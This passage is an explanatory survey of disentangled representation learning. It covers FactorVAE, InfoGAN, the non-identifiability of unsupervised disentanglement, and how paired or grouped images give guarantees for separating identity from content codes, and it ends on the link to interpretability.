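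γ KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) ⋯ q(z_d) ).

The total correlation of a code is zero exactly when its d dimensions are independent. FactorVAE estimates it with a discriminator trained to tell real codes from shuffled ones, in which each number comes from a different picture. The easier the real and shuffled codes are to tell apart, the more the dimensions depend on one another. Kim and Mnih note that a low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentangling. For example, a code of independent noise has a total correlation of zero but carries no information about the picture.

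Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, start from the generator instead. An ordinary adversarial generator turns random noise z into pictures. InfoGAN gives it a few additional random numbers u and rewards it when those numbers can be recovered from the picture. *Where and What?* (2021) writes the objective as

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(u, z)))] − β I(u; G(u, z)),

which training minimises over the generator G and maximises over the discriminator D. The mutual information is hard to compute, so a further network learns to predict u from the picture, and its accuracy supplies a lower bound.

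According to *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), the numbers in u came to represent the type, rotation and width of handwritten digits, and the width and rotation of 3D faces and chairs. On CelebA they represented head direction, glasses, hairstyle and emotion. None of these factors is a person's identity, which depends on the nose, jaw, skin and much else. A method that gives every factor its own number will therefore spread identity over many numbers, and someone then has to sort them into an identity code and a content code.

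### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

The larger difficulty is that the images don't determine the factors. Suppose one number v₁ describes the car, another number v₂ the camera angle, and both are independent standard normal variables. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (v₁ − v₂)/√2, u₂ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2.

Each new number has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so u₁ and u₂ are again independent standard normals.

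If a generator G draws the pictures from v₁ and v₂, a second generator can draw them from u₁ and u₂ by first turning the axes back:

G′(u₁, u₂) = G( (u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₂ − u₁)/√2 ).

Both generators produce the same pictures in the same proportions. But a car at v = (1, 0) has u = (0.71, 0.71), and moving the camera to v₂ = 1 changes u to (0, 1.41). Both numbers in u change, although the car is the same. Changing u₁ alone would change both the car and the angle. Someone who has only the pictures, even infinitely many, cannot tell whether v or u generated them, and a code that is disentangled for one pair is mixed for the other. The example also covers the split into an identity code and a content code, with the car as the identity and the angle as the content.

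The theorem of Locatello and colleagues generalises this. For any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere each component of f(z) depends on every component of z. The proof replaces each factor by its percentile and each percentile by the matching value of a standard normal variable, rotates the axes, and then reverses the first two steps. The factors therefore don't have to be normal. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors.

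It also assumes continuous factors, which Cars3D does not have, but a cruder argument applies there. If the 17,568 pictures are placed in random order in a grid of 183 rows and 96 columns, the row and column numbers of a randomly chosen picture are independent, just as car and viewpoint are, but neither number has any meaning. The correct grid can be distinguished from a random one only because the pictures in each row look like the same car, and using that resemblance requires an assumption about images.

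Such assumptions are compatible with the theorem, which covers every conceivable generator, whereas real images have structure and networks reach some solutions more easily than others. Locatello and colleagues say in their commentary that a model may naturally converge to the right factors.

The variational autoencoder has one such preference built in, because its encoder adds noise to each dimension separately. Suppose that redrawing a picture requires knowing the car to within 0.1 but the angle only to within 0.5. The encoder can add exactly these amounts of noise in the original axes. In the turned axes, the same tolerances require noise with a correlation of −0.92 between the two numbers, which this encoder cannot produce, so the mixed code has a higher loss. If both factors required the same precision, the preference would disappear. The bias therefore selects axes by how precisely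 each must be known to redraw the picture, and these axes may not match what a person would call the car and the angle.

### Fourteen thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested how well such biases work in practice. The 2019 version of their study covers more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, and the journal version covers more than 14,000 on eight. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, including beta-VAE and FactorVAE. They trained each method 50 times at each of six penalty strengths, using different random starting points, or seeds. All the models used the same network architecture, with ten numbers in the code.

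They then tried to predict each model's disentanglement scores from how it had been trained. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A model with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

The lucky runs are hard to recognise without labels, because computing the disentanglement scores requires them. Locatello and colleagues checked whether quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error or the total correlation, could replace the scores, and found no clear pattern. They also tried choosing the settings on a labelled dataset and using them elsewhere. The chosen setting did at least as well as a random one 82% of the time when only the seed changed, 60% when the dataset changed, and 53% when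 both the dataset and the measure of disentanglement changed.

As beta-VAE's penalty rose, total correlation generally fell in the penalized noisy codes, which the generator receives in training. But total correlation rose in the encoder's noise-free mean, which people normally use as the representation.

Locatello and colleagues tested the common argument that disentangled codes reduce the number of labelled examples a later task needs. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from each code, once with 100 examples and once with 10,000, and divided the first accuracy by the second. Models with better disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The main exception was Shapes3D, where two of the scores correlated with higher ratios for one type of classifier. On dSprites and its variants, models with better scores did have higher accuracy, but some of the scores may partly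 measure how much information the code holds, which would produce the same correlation.

Locatello and colleagues point out limits to these negative results. Hardly any of the models separated the factors reliably, so better-separated codes might still help. The task also makes little use of the code's structure. They also cite experiments in which disentanglement did help, on fairness and on visual puzzles that require reasoning about the factors in a series of images.

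One response to the study is to look for a way to choose models without labels. The commentary mentions a heuristic by Duan and colleagues that favours settings with stable results across runs. Stability is a reasonable sign of a bias, since runs without one should produce different axes. But every run could also learn the same mixture of car and angle.

### Factors that occur together

In all the study's datasets, the factors are independent and every combination is equally common. This is rarely true of photographs taken outside the laboratory. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (Träuble et al., 2020) examines this problem.

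The losses themselves give a reason to expect trouble. Suppose that photographers tend to photograph long cars from higher up, so that car length v₁ and camera height v₂, each with variance 1, have a correlation of 0.6. For normal variables, a code that records each factor in its own dimension then has a total correlation of

−½ ln(1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.22.

Rotating the code's axes by 45 degrees mixes the factors but gives a total correlation of zero, because the covariance of u₁ and u₂ is half the difference between the variances of v₁ and v₂, which are equal. With γ = 10, FactorVAE's total correlation penalty is 2.2 higher for the correct code than for the mixed one. The term meant to separate the factors therefore favours mixing them, although other parts of the loss may outweigh this.

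Labels for some of the factors do not always separate factors that usually occur together. The version of LORD adapted to partial labels had labels for beards, but it still turned a woman into a man when used to add a beard. To learn that two such factors are separate, a network needs either examples that break the pattern, such as long cars photographed from low down, or pairs of pictures in which only one of the factors changes.

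### Giving the two codes different roles

Ren and colleagues looked for only two groups of factors instead of individual factors. They assumed that content is whatever matters most for reconstruction, and used this assumption in place of identity labels.

As in LORD, the method stores vectors and adjusts them during training, but each picture also has its own identity vector, because nothing indicates which pictures show the same person. The two vectors enter the generator differently. The method first normalises the content vector c, so that the content vectors of all pictures roughly follow one shared distribution. The identity vector e then sets a scale and a shift:

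f_σ(e) · c + f_μ(e),

where f_σ and f_μ are single network layers. A further term limits how much information each vector can hold and relaxes the limit gradually, so that the content vectors fill up first.

On CelebA, the order in which the generator learned fits the assumption. It first drew an average face, then began to turn the faces, and added individual features last. When Ren and colleagues joined the two vectors end to end, the network separated almost nothing meaningful. When they used the scale and shift without normalisation, pose and identity stayed mixed.

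The method was compared with LORD, a landmark method, and a FactorVAE whose dimensions had been sorted by hand into content and identity. The Chairs dataset contains rendered chairs seen from all sides. Each cell of the table gives the swap error, a probe's accuracy at predicting identity from the content code, and its accuracy at predicting content from the identity code, in that order. Lower is better for all three, except that for CelebA the last number is the error in predicting facial landmarks from the identity code, where higher is better.

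| Method | Cars3D | Chairs | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORD (with identity labels) | 0.089 / 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.121 / 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.163 / 0.01 / 4.42 |
| FactorVAE, sorted by hand | 0.190 / 0.01 / 0.07 | 0.287 / 0.01 / 0.14 | 0.369 / 0.00 / 5.34 |
| Landmark method | not applicable | not applicable | 0.185 / 0.11 / 5.42 |
| Ren and colleagues | 0.082 / 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.190 / 0.05 / 0.66 |  0.161 / 0.05 / 4.15 |

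On cars and faces, Ren and colleagues' swaps are as good as LORD's, which is remarkable for a method that uses no labels. The probe results are less favourable. On Chairs, a probe can predict the viewpoint from the identity code two times out of three. Ren and colleagues object that probes do better on larger codes, and that FactorVAE leaks little only because its codes contain little information. The second point is convincing, since FactorVAE has the worst swaps on two of the three datasets and nearly the worst on Chairs. The first does not explain why their codes leak more than LORD's if they ran LORD at its usual code sizes, which are the same as theirs.

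The method also depends on settings that someone has to choose. Ren and colleagues assume normally distributed poses for CelebA and evenly distributed ones for Chairs, and use a different normalisation for each. With other code sizes, the content code for faces held expression and face shape as well as pose. They acknowledge that the method fails on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories look very different from one another. When the pictures show both frogs and lorries, there is no reason to expect pose to have the largest effect on the pixels.

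### Landmarks, known movements and clusters

A narrower assumption is that content is geometry. The landmark method in the table, by Wayne Wu and colleagues (2019), makes the content code represent the positions of points in the image. Such a code cannot represent colour or texture. It can still reveal the shape of a face, which may be why a probe recognised the person from it 11% of the time, about twice as often as from the content code of Ren and colleagues. Cars and chairs have no suitable landmarks for this method.

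Other methods fix the type of movement in advance. SpatialVAE restricts the content code to three numbers, one for rotation within the picture plane and two for shifts, and its generator draws the object on a grid rotated and shifted by these amounts. The identity code has to hold everything else. Harmony allows a wider range of movements that can be written as formulas, and VITAE allows flexible warping of the image. If the data contain a different type of movement, these methods cannot represent it. On LineMod, the set of 15 objects seen from many viewpoints, changing the content code of SpatialVAE or Harmony only rotates the picture, which cannot turn a front view of a duck into a back view.

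Clustering can also create identities, a long-established practice in cryo-electron tomography, which produces 3D images of proteins inside cells. *Unsupervised SE(3) Disentanglement for in situ Macromolecular Morphology Identification from Cryo-Electron Tomography* (2026) describes the traditional method, which keeps a template for each class of protein, estimates the class and orientation of the protein in each small 3D image, updates the templates, and repeats. The clusters can correspond to proteins because the method undoes rotations and shifts before comparing images. The 2026 work uses a neural network but still separates shape specifically from rotation and shift.

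Without a known movement to undo, clusters may not correspond to identities. If pose affects face photographs more than identity does, as Ren and colleagues found for CelebA, then sorting the photographs by appearance will tend to put everyone looking left into one cluster. LORD could train on such clusters without difficulty, but its "identity" vectors would then encode pose.

### Rotated copies instead of labels

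A protein can also bend and open, and no simple formula describes these changes. DualContrast, by Uddin and Xu, is meant for this case. The method is a variational autoencoder with two codes and two contrastive losses:

L_identity = dist(e, e_rot) + sim(e, e_other),

L_content = dist(c₁, c₂) + sim(c, c_rot).

Here e and c are the identity and content codes of a picture, e_rot and c_rot are those of a rotated copy, and e_other is the identity code of another picture chosen at random. The first loss makes the identity code stay the same under rotation and differ between pictures, while the last term makes the content code change with rotation. The remaining term, dist(c₁, c₂), compares the content codes of two generated pictures. The method generates each picture by combining a random content code with the identity code of a real picture, then encodes the two results to get c₁ and c₂. The reverse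 step of Jha and colleagues is similar, but it uses the same random content code for both pictures, whereas DualContrast draws a different one for each. The term therefore pulls together the content codes of pictures that may have different poses.

The assumption is that the content code will capture other changes, such as a new viewpoint or a protein bending, as well as rotation. Uddin and Xu limit this to changes that alter the pixels only slightly, and say that the method may treat larger changes as identity. Ren and colleagues instead assume that the changes with the largest effect on the pixels are content. The images alone could not have shown which assumption to use, but each suits its own data, since a protein that bends still looks much like itself, while turning a head changes most of a photograph.

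Uddin and Xu used linear probes to predict identity from each code. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy from the identity code, which should be high, and the second is the accuracy from the content code, which should be close to chance.

| Method | Handwritten digits | LineMod objects | Simulated proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVAE | 0.81 / 0.28 | 0.95 / 0.32 | 0.69 / 0.93 |
| Harmony | 0.82 / 0.31 | 0.90 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.01 |
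| VITAE | 0.77 / 0.32 | 0.92 / 0.90 | not tested |
| Autoencoder with two codes, no contrastive loss | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
| DualContrast | 0.89 / 0.31 | 0.95 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.56 |
| Chance | about 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

DualContrast has the best identity codes, but its content codes still leak a good deal. On LineMod, SpatialVAE has an equally good identity code and leaks less, although its content code cannot represent the viewpoint. Harmony's 0.01 on the proteins is hard to interpret as an accuracy, because guessing among three equally common proteins would give 0.33.

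The protein data consist of 18,000 simulated 3D images with very heavy noise. They show nucleosomes (DNA wound around a protein core), the spike protein of SARS-CoV-2, and a unit of fatty acid synthase, each in six states. Uddin and Xu sorted the identity codes into four clusters and averaged the images in each. The averages showed the synthase, the nucleosome and two forms of the spike. Sorting the nucleosome images by their content codes revealed four of the six nucleosome states. With Harmony, one average was an unrealistic mixture of synthase and spike, and its nucleosome images yielded only one state.

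This result is strong given that the method's first loss treats any two random pictures as different identities, even though there are only three proteins and a third of those pairs show the same one. The separation is still incomplete. A probe recovered the protein's state from the content code 86% of the time, but also from the identity code 64% of the time.

Uddin, Armouti and Xu (2025) present the same method with further tests in *Unsupervised Identification of Protein Compositions and Conformations via Implicit Content-Transformation Disentanglement*. They now count the spike's form after it fuses with a cell as a fourth protein because its composition differs, so one of the spike's six states is now treated as a separate identity.

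Uddin and colleagues also replaced rotation with other alterations on LineMod, but the content code controlled the viewpoint only with rotation. The probe results would not have revealed this difference. With blurring, the accuracies were 0.92 from the identity code and 0.47 from the content code, about the same as with rotation, but changing the content code had no effect on the generated picture. Uddin and colleagues conclude that this content code captures nothing. However, a probe could not identify one of 15 objects 47% of the time from an empty code, so it is more likely that the generator did not use the information in the code.

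The ablations on digits show a similar problem. Uddin and Xu score separation by the gap between the two probe accuracies, with a larger gap counting as better separation. Without the loss on the identity code, this gap rose from 0.58 to 0.66, even though the content code no longer affected the picture.

### Identity information under other names

The methods of Ren and colleagues and of Uddin and Xu train without identity labels, but they still use people's knowledge of the images. Ren and colleagues use a perceptual loss, which relies on a network trained on labelled photographs. They also supplied their version of the landmark method with external landmarks, so they call it semi-supervised. The evidence for using rotation in DualContrast comes from tests on LineMod, whose objects are known. Someone with a new kind of image and no labels would have to hope that rotation still works.

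Several other methods described as unsupervised are given inputs grouped by identity. Uddin and colleagues point out that a line of work on separating body shape from pose in 3D meshes is called unsupervised but uses information about which meshes show the same individual. The method in *Unsupervised disentanglement of content and style via variance-invariance constraints* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns from sequences and relies on content varying more than style between fragments of one sample, so it needs the fragments grouped by sample. Denton and Birodkar's DrNet similarly needs frames grouped by video.

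In such cases, "unsupervised" means that nobody had to write the labels by hand. But LORD uses identity labels only to tell which pictures show the same person, and never uses the celebrities' names.

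## What related images can guarantee

Grouping images by person or by video helps with training and also changes what researchers can prove. With two related images, they can rule out many wrong codes that they can't rule out with single images.

The example of axes turned by 45 degrees shows how related images can rule out a code. The first number could describe a person instead of a car, and the second the angle of the head. Two photographs of one person might then have the values (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the original code, and (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41) in the turned one. The first number should be the same for both photographs because they show the same person, and this is true only in the original code.

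### Recovering a block or a single number

Von Kügelgen and colleagues define what it means to recover a whole block of factors. Their "content" is the part that two views share, which here is identity. The data and the assumptions identify this block if every solution that fits them satisfies

ê = h(e),

where e is the true identity, ê is the learned identity code and h is an invertible function. Because h is invertible, the code keeps everything about the identity. Because h has no other input, the code holds nothing about the pose beyond what the identity itself reveals.

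The function h may be any invertible function, so it can rescale and mix the numbers inside the block, even nonlinearly. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) compares this with the stricter goal of recovering single factors, where each learned number depends on only one true factor. For a shape at horizontal position 3 and vertical position 1, one encoder might output 3 and 1, and another their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Both codes contain the same information, so probing the whole code does not distinguish them. But moving the shape sideways changes one number in the first code and both numbers in the second. Similarly, an identity block can contain a person's jaw width and nose length without any single number representing either.

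### What each kind of pair secures

A swap can go wrong by showing the wrong person or by showing the wrong pose. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, treat these as separate failures. The identity code is consistent if the person stays the same whatever content code one combines it with:

E ‖ id(G(e, c)) − id(G(e, c′)) ‖² = 0,

where G is the generator and id is a perfect measurement of who is in a picture. The identity code is restricted to identity if replacing it leaves the pose alone:

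E ‖ pose(G(e, c)) − pose(G(e′, c)) ‖² = 0.

Disentanglement requires both.

Pairs of photographs of the same person guarantee consistency. A generator trained on them makes its own pairs by combining one identity code with two randomly drawn content codes. If these pairs have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, both pictures in each must show the same person, because every real pair does. Shu and colleagues prove that labels for a factor also guarantee its consistency, as do comparisons, such as which of two people is older, if the factor has an order. Pairs, labels and comparisons do not guarantee restrictiveness.

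Pairs of images of the same car can make an identity code consistent without restricting it to identity, a problem called the reference ambiguity. For example, a generator could draw car A at 30° and car B at −30° from the same content code. Its identity code is consistent because it always produces the right car, but replacing A's identity code with B's also changes the angle. More pairs of the same car do not help, because no pair relates A's angles to B's.

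Comparing pairs of different people in the same pose guarantees that the content code is consistent, which is equivalent to the identity code being restrictive. Reed and colleagues' triples and BEACON's synthetic pairs both provide this kind of information.

Datasets with different pairs can also complement each other. If pairs in one dataset share the person and the lighting, and pairs in another share the person and the hairstyle, training on both guarantees consistency for the person alone. If consistency holds for each factor individually, the representation is fully disentangled.

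Shu and colleagues tested these predictions with generative adversarial networks on five datasets, including Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. None of the five contained faces. On Shapes3D, the results agreed with the theory except in one test of combined datasets, where the generator had failed to fit the data. Consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across 864 models, although neither implies the other.

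Since the supervision does not guarantee this correlation, Shu and colleagues attribute it to the networks' biases. They suspect the correlation has led many researchers, including Gabbay and Hoshen, to think that labels for one factor are enough to disentangle that factor. LORD's results on Cars3D fit this explanation, because the cars ended up sharing a viewpoint convention that LORD's loss did not require.

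With pairs, one can also check consistency without labels for the factors. One takes the average squared difference between the identity codes of two photographs of the same person, divides it by the average for two random photographs, and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfectly consistent code scores 1. Shu and colleagues found that such scores could replace the usual disentanglement measures, which require labels, for choosing a model's settings.

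### Pairs that share unknown factors

The methods described so far require knowing which factor the two images share. Locatello and colleagues drop this requirement in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020). Their model generates the first image from independently drawn factors, then redraws a random selection of those factors to generate the second. The learner receives only the two images.

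Their method can be used without knowing how many factors changed in each pair. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), however, the guarantee holds only when that number is known, though it does not require knowing which factors changed. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) assumes that the number is constant and adds a separate strategy for data in which it varies.

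Knowing how many factors change between paired images helps rule out codes that mix factors. Suppose the two images in each pair differ only in pose, only in lighting or only in hairstyle. A correct code then has exactly one number that differs between the two images. If a code mixes pose and lighting, changing the pose alone alters two numbers, so the code can be rejected.

The result recovers single factors only if every factor changes in some of the pairs. Jaw width and nose length stay the same in two photographs of one person, at least when the photographs are taken close together. Such pairs therefore cannot separate jaw width from nose length, and can at most recover identity as a single block of factors.

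### Why matching two photographs isolates identity

This is the case that von Kügelgen and colleagues analyse. The first photograph is G(e, c) and the second is G(e, c′), with the same identity and possibly different content. The encoder g turns a photograph x into numbers between 0 and 1, and training minimises

E ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x′ is the second photograph and H is the entropy of the codes, a measure of how widely they spread. The first term asks for matching codes, and the second prevents the useless solution in which every photograph gets the same code.

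As a simple example, suppose identity and head angle are each a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two photographs have unrelated head angles.

| Code for a photograph | Average squared difference in a pair | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |
| head angle c | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| half the identity, e/2 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| identity e | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| reversed identity, 1 − e | 0 | 0 | 0 |

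The best codes contain only the identity, but the loss does not determine a code's direction, so reversing it gives an equally good code. When the block has several numbers, many more versions are equally good.

The proof generalises this table. One encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss ignores the content and rescales the identity so that its codes fill the available space evenly. Any other encoder with the same loss must therefore also give both photographs in a pair the same code and fill the space evenly. Suppose its code still depended on the pose for some photographs. Pairs with slightly different poses occur near those photographs, and some of them would get different codes, which contradicts the perfect match. So the code depends on identity alone. A smooth encoder whose codes fill the space evenly also cannot give different identities the same code, so the code is an invertible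 function of identity.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The generator is smooth and invertible, so each photograph determines all of its factors.
- The factors are continuous, and all combinations of their values are possible.
- Each content factor has some chance of changing within a pair, and can then move to any nearby value.
- The encoder has as many output numbers as the identity has dimensions.

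Identity and content need not be independent.

The InfoNCE loss used in contrastive learning approaches the loss above as the number of comparison images grows, so the theorem helps explain why contrastive learning works. The theorem does not cover the content code, so a method could recover identity perfectly and still encode the same pose differently for each person.

### From true pairs to altered copies

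Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data, with five shared and five changing numbers mixed by a small network. A regression recovered the shared numbers almost perfectly from the code (R² of at least 0.98). For the changing numbers, R² was 0.07 when all the numbers were independent and 0.80 when the shared numbers influenced the changing ones. The 0.80 is consistent with the theorem because the shared numbers partly predict the changing ones, just as knowing who a person is helps predict how often she smiles. A probe can therefore find apparent leakage even in a perfect identity code.

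What the code held also depended on its size. A code that was too small held a mixture of the shared numbers, while one that was too large also held some of the changing numbers in its remaining space, because this increased the entropy.

For a harder test, they rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a human head, in varying positions, rotations and colours. When they made pairs by changing the true factors and rendering the object again, a probe always identified the kind of object from the code. When they instead used the altered copies common in contrastive learning, the probe's accuracy depended on the alteration. It was 42% with colour distortion alone, 14% with small crops alone, which is the rate expected from guessing among seven kinds, and 100% with both.

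The kind of object stays the same under all these alterations, so by the theorem, the code should contain it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the alterations break the theorem's assumptions. Distorting the colours, for example, can produce combinations that the renderer never would, and an encoder can match two copies by whatever these new variations have in common. The researchers found a similar trend on more than a million real images of objects moved by a robot arm. Two photographs of one person are more like the re-rendered pairs than the altered copies, because a camera took both, but these experiments contain no such photographs.

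### Men and women instead of pairs

Sometimes images are sorted into domains, such as photographs of men and photographs of women, but not paired across them. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* gives conditions for separating content from style in this case. It defines content as what has the same distribution in every domain, such as expression, and style as what differs between domains. This definition of content is close to the one used here, but style in this example covers only features typical of men or women, which are only part of a person's identity.

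The proof has two steps. The first shows that the learned content code matches the true content up to an invertible function. Content has the same distribution in both domains, so if the code included some of the style, its distribution should differ between them. The second step uses the condition about perpendicular changes to show that the learned style code contains no content. A small change in the true content moves the image at right angles to every change of style. If it also altered the learned style code, part of the movement would lie along a style direction, which contradicts the condition. When the directions are only roughly perpendicular, the content code is still recoverable, but the style code may contain traces of content.

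The first step rests on a strong assumption about sets of images in which the included content depends on the style, such as all photographs of men facing right or women facing left. The theorem requires every such set to have different probabilities in at least two domains. If men and women both face left and right equally often, the example set makes up half of each domain, and the assumption fails. The distributions then do not rule out a code that reverses left and right for women, which is the reference ambiguity again.

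The tests include real photographs of animals and celebrities. For pictures translated from one domain to another, FID (lower is better) was 7.1 on the animals and 12.9 on the celebrities, compared with 10.5 and 24.6 for an earlier method that assumes independence. Without the term for perpendicular changes, altering an animal's pose also turned a tiger into a leopard. This is useful evidence that the term helps, but FID measures realism, and the faces have no known factors to check the codes against. The faces are also labeled only as male or female in training, so the labels don't identify which pictures show the same person.

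### Alterations that separate single factors

Smith asks how to choose alterations that identify single factors within a block. The method randomly shifts the factors around a fixed average for each image. It also gives each image its own alteration strength, which it records. Two factors can be told apart if their variances change differently with this strength.

Suppose an image of strength s shifts sideways with variance eˢ and vertically with variance e²ˢ. At s = 0 both variances are 1, and the sum and difference of the two positions are uncorrelated, as are the positions themselves. At s = 1 the variances are 2.7 and 7.4, and the sum and difference (each divided by √2) have a covariance of (2.7 − 7.4)/2, or about −2.3. A code whose numbers must vary independently for every image can therefore hold the positions but not their sum and difference. Smith proves that factors with different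 responses can be identified individually, up to their order, scale and starting point, while factors with the same response remain mixed in a block. The proof assumes that the shifts are normally distributed and that the strengths and averages occur in all combinations.

On dSprites, Smith used shifts and zooms to target horizontal position, vertical position and size. The average correlation between each factor and its matching number in the code rose from 0.84 to 0.93 when the strength of the shifts and zooms varied between images. Prediction from the whole code hardly changed (R² of 0.88 and 0.85), so the variation affected where the code stored the information more than how much it stored. With the strongest variation, the correlation fell to 0.58. On Shapes3D, Smith aimed to give each of three colours its own pair of numbers, but the separation was only partial.

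Smith did not test natural images. Shifting and zooming a photograph is easy, but separating jaw width from nose length this way would require altering only the jaw, by a controlled random amount.

### Separating both codes without redrawing the image

The theorem about matching photographs covers only the identity code. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of image pairs to recover both the identity code and the content code without a generator.

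The first kind consists of related states of a changing scene. All the factors, z, are normally distributed and drift according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) ε,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and ε is fresh noise. An earlier result shows that an encoder trained to match the codes of such states, while keeping them spread out, recovers all the factors up to a rotation or reflection. This may still mix identity with content, so that the identity code is Ae + Bc for some matrices A and B.

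The two images in the second kind of pair share the same identity, so their identity codes differ by B(c − c′), which training pushes to zero. If the differences in content cover every direction, B must be zero. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so the content code cannot contain any identity either. Each code is then correct up to a rotation or reflection within its own block, which is a much more specific guarantee than being correct up to an arbitrary invertible function.

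Hua and colleagues also bound the error when the match is imperfect:

‖B‖ ≤ √(ε/μ),

where ε now stands for the average squared mismatch and μ for how much the content varies in its least variable direction. A mismatch of 0.01 limits B to 0.1 if μ is 1. If μ is only 0.01, the limit is 1, which allows identity and content to trade places completely in one direction. For faces, this could happen if lighting and head angle nearly always changed together, as they might when a studio photographer moves around a sitter.

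On simulated data, the size of B was 0.003 for SplitJEPA, 0.33 without the identity pairs and 1.06 with the pairs shuffled. Hua and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to push a cube and moved the camera. The robot succeeded 72% of the time with the shared code, compared with 48% with R3M, an existing encoder for robot vision. But it succeeded 75% of the time when it also had the code for what varies, so discarding that code does not explain its robustness. Neither test involves faces, and photographs from different points in a celebrity's career are unlikely to follow the assumed drift.

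### Guarantees with weaker or wrong assumptions

Two further works from 2026 examine what can still be guaranteed when such assumptions fail. In *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider noise that depends on the factors of interest. Their example is a chest X-ray, in which a disease may affect how deeply the patient breathes in, and both affect many parts of the image. Earlier proofs assume that different parts of the image are independent once the disease is known, which is false here. Li and colleagues show that the factors remain identifiable as a block if the departure from independence is small enough, and they bound the error for larger departures. The bound depends partly on how the hidden factors affect the image, which is unknown for photographs. The main tests use synthetic data.

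Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, try to recover the part that changes. They compare environments in which different factors have different distributions, without knowing which ones. Together, the environments must reveal every direction in the changing part, and no factor outside that part may influence one inside it. Faces are likely to break the second condition, since a person's character affects how often she smiles. Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow this kind of influence, but their theorem recovers only the part that stays the same.

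The tests use images of a simulated robot arm from two cameras. When the data met a standard set of assumptions, the method estimated the joint angles about as well as a supervised network that had labels for 5% of the poses. Acartürk and colleagues then used videos that broke these assumptions in several ways. With a code of 32 numbers, a regression on the designated block explained 61% of the variance in the joint angles, compared with 23% when they trained the model only to reconstruct its input. This is encouraging, although the regression doesn't measure what the block leaves out.

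### Where face collections break the assumptions

Most of these theorems assume that a picture determines all of its factors. A photograph of someone in sunglasses does not determine the shape of their eyes, and a profile hides half the face. An encoder can give such a picture the same complete identity code as a clear frontal photograph only by recognising the person and filling in the missing features from memory.

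The theorem also requires identity to be exactly constant within a pair. In photographs taken decades apart, a person's skin, weight and hairline change, and the nose may look different too. All of these would then be classed as content, and the identity code would contain less information than a friend would use to recognise the person.

The opposite problem occurs when something that should vary does not. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the content of the second photograph depends on the content of the first, but not directly on who is pictured. A celebrity who smiles in every picture violates this assumption, because she will also smile in the second photograph, while someone else who smiles in the first may well be serious in the second.

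A dataset may lack some combinations of factors. Shu and colleagues' rule for combining datasets requires a chain of possible faces between any two combinations, where each step changes only factors in one of the two sets of factors. If a collection contained only bearded men and clean-shaven women, no such chain would connect the two groups, and the rule could not guarantee that beards are separated from sex. Adding a few clean-shaven men would complete the chain.

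The theorem about matching photographs also treats identity as continuous, with every possible face represented, whereas a real collection such as CelebA covers a limited number of people. An encoder could match all their pairs perfectly by memorising a unique code for each person, and it might still fail on a new face. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also assume that the number of identity dimensions is known. Nobody knows this number for faces, and their experiments show that a code of the wrong size either loses part of the identity or includes some of the content.

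## The argument that separated factors are interpretable

The theorems about related images concern which information a code contains. Many researchers also expect separating this information to make the code readable, so that a person could inspect it and understand the picture it describes. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) states that separating factors into variables with semantic meaning helps make representations explainable. *Network Dissection* (2017), which matches neurons with recognisable things, suggests that if a network's representation is partly disentangled, one could "simply read out the separated factors". More recently, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states that interpreting a network requires disentangling its components into parts that each stand for one concept.

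The argument has three premises:

- Images arise from a small number of factors that people can name.
- Training can give each factor its own part of the code.
- If a part of the code holds only one factor, a person can name that part and read it.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, give a reason to expect that the factors have names. Different categories of things tend to form separate clusters in the data. People may have discovered these clusters, named them, and passed the names on through their culture. A network that finds the same clusters would then find categories that already have names.

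Bengio and colleagues themselves, however, argue for disentangling because it makes representations robust and reusable. It is hard to know in advance which factors a task will need, so they would rather separate the factors than discard any. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) points out that a person's identity may dominate the pixels of a photograph even when the task is to recognise the expression. A code that separates identity from expression would help with recognising either, whether or not people could interpret it.

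*Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016) defines a representation as interpretable if a person can predict how changing the picture will change the code, and how changing the code will change the picture. People can easily imagine how a chair will look if they rotate it by 90° in a graphics program, but not how a picture will look if they change a number in an ordinary autoencoder's code. Whitney argues that people tend to use highly disentangled representations of what they see and hear, so they could follow the code of a network that separated the same factors.

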